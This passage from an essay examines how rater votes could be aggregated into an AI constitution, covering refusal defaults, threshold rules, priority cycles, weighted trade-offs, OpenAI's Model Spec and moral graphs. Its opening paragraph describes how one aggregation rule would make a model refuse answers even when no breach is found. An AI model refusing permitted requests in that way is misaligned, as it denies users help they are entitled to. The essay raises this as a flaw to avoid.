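The three propositions in the example have too few links to rule out a default. Dietrich and List mention rules, studied by Nehring and Puppe, that return to a fixed verdict whenever the oligarchs disagree. If all three raters are oligarchs, the only default that never leads to a contradiction here is to find no breach, accept the rule, and refuse. The raters in the table disagree about all three propositions, so the group would refuse to answer even though it found no breach. A single rater could always force a refusal, so this aggregation rule would make the model overcautious.

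A developer could also use a threshold rule, requiring more than two thirds of raters to accept a proposition. "Breach", "rule" and "don't refuse" could then never all pass, by the same counting argument that rules out cycles. But the group might accept the premises without the conclusion. If 80 out of 100 raters accept "breach" and 80 accept "rule", as few as 60 may accept both, so "refuse" could get only 60 votes and fail. A model that read the two accepted propositions would probably infer "refuse" anyway.

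The most practical solution is to stop deciding each proposition separately. A developer can let raters vote on the premises and derive the verdict, or let them vote on the verdict and leave the reasons undecided. Voting on the premises is clearly better for a constitution that has to cover new cases, because nobody can vote in advance on every answer. The developer should still test the resulting rules on cases and show raters the verdicts, since two of the three raters here would object to the refusal.

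### Setting priorities among principles

Suppose three raters all accept privacy, honesty and helpfulness as principles but put them in different orders of priority:

- Privacy, honesty, helpfulness
- Honesty, helpfulness, privacy
- Helpfulness, privacy, honesty

The intersection rule keeps all three principles but no order between them. It also favours weak principles. Everyone who thinks a chatbot must never reveal private facts presumably also thinks privacy matters, but many people think privacy matters without accepting an absolute ban. The weaker statement therefore has at least as much support, so a high threshold is more likely to keep it. *C3AI* describes earlier research in which a few general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. A constitution containing only what everyone accepts may therefore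 steer a model away from obvious harm but give it little help with a request about a neighbour.

Majority voting again produces a Condorcet cycle, with privacy above honesty, honesty above helpfulness, and helpfulness above privacy. If one answer best protects privacy, another is the most honest, and a third is the most helpful, then whichever of them a model chooses, these priorities rank another above it.

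Raters could instead say how much one principle should weigh against another. Suppose three raters say that a unit of privacy is worth one, two and four units of helpfulness, respectively. If revealing a fact adds more than four units of helpfulness for each unit of privacy lost, all three would reveal it. If it adds less than one, all three would withhold it. If it adds between one and four, they disagree, and the constitution leaves the conflict to the model's judgment.

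Huang and colleagues left all such conflicts to the model, and they say that choosing trade-offs "will need much more human input and care". But training can turn even an unordered list into a set of priorities. The method selects principles from the list as it labels pairs of answers, so the principles act like raters whose labels are pooled in the fit. Suppose it selects a helpfulness principle three times as often as a privacy principle, and each label follows the selected principle. When the two conflict, 75% of the labels favour the more helpful answer, so its reward is about 1.1 points higher if the reward fits that pair exactly. With $\beta=5$, the final stage of training multiplies the odds of the more helpful answer over the other by 243. A slight imbalance in the list can become a strong priority that nobody voted for, and merging duplicates by hand only partly prevents this.

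### A constitution with one value as its foundation

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec is partly ordered, although the company chose the order itself instead of deriving it from votes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation of its approach.

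Faithfulness doesn't always prevail over preventing harm, because the Spec contains firm safety boundaries that a user can't remove. "Foundation" therefore describes a starting point for interpreting the other four values more than a rank above them. Even if faithfulness always came first, only four of the ten pairs among the five values would have an order, and 24 complete rankings would fit the document.

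The Spec is more definite about whose instructions count. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy largely unchanged from the previous version. Some rules are fixed, users can explicitly override others, and the weakest defaults no longer apply when context suggests the user wants something else. An order of authority can settle a conflict between a developer and a user even when the document doesn't rank the values behind their instructions.

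It can't settle a conflict within one person's request. The Spec discusses a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it later. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it may not treat a prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. This leaves the decision to the user without ranking faithfulness against care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* supports relying on the model's judgment elsewhere because more capable models will meet situations that their instructions don't address.

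Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples avoid the hard cases. In those examples, several considerations support the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model can learn which should take priority when they conflict. Better examples could show which value takes priority in particular cases without ranking the two values for every situation.

### Should a constitution leave conflicts open?

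A complete ranking of principles would be too crude even if everyone agreed on it. If privacy always came before helpfulness, a chatbot could not say which neighbour was organising the street party if the answer revealed anything private at all. Leaving the principles unranked lets the decision depend on how much privacy and how much help are at stake.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives a deeper reason, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism. Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them can't be resolved without sacrificing something important. If he is right, no right weights exist to be discovered, and any constitution that claimed to state them would be wrong.

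But Spizzirri doesn't think leaving options unranked solves the problem. The model still has to act, which leads back to Wang's Resolution Problem. If it neither asks a person nor chooses arbitrarily, it must apply a hidden weighting. On this view, an instruction to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict between the two. Spizzirri concludes that the main danger is a specification that nobody can revise anymore, and recommends systems whose values keep developing through interaction.

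Pluralism supports leaving some gaps, but we can't infer pluralism from a gap in a group's constitution. Each of the three raters above has a complete order of priorities, and the intersection rule still returns no priorities. That gap comes from disagreement between people, and bargaining or a fair vote might settle it. A gap would be better evidence for pluralism if each rater had thought about a conflict at length and still couldn't rank the two principles. The Polis votes can't distinguish these cases, because the researchers never asked about conflicts.

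Spizzirri's point about hidden weightings is the best reason to keep gaps in the constitution small. When the constitution doesn't settle a conflict, the outcome depends on the labelling model, the starting model and the mix of principles in training, all of which the developer controls. Raters who thought they were leaving a question open may be leaving it to the developer. Explaining the reasons behind a principle can narrow that discretion. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which sets out the company's own vision for its model, takes this approach. This is harder to do by public vote because the reasons most people accept may not support the rule most people want (the doctrinal paradox).

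In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed collecting priorities directly and recording them in what they call a moral graph. A chatbot interviews people about what they think matters in a specific situation and turns each answer into a short description of a value. Other participants then look at pairs of these values and say whether moving from one to the other would make a person wiser in that situation. Each such judgment adds an arrow to the graph, and the model acts on the values that the arrows lead to.

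Each arrow in the graph applies to a particular situation, so privacy can rank above candour in gossip about a neighbour and below it in a medical emergency. The graph can also leave two values unranked where people see neither as an improvement on the other, so it fits incomplete orderings better than a single list of priorities. But combining the arrows raises the same problems with transitivity and independence as combining comparisons of answers.

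The proposal also relies on people agreeing about which changes are wiser. Agreement seems plausible when one value includes a consideration the other leaves out. But if Berlin is right, some thoughtful people will see a move from privacy to candour as progress and others as a loss. The graph will then have arrows in both directions and won't determine what the model should say about the neighbour.
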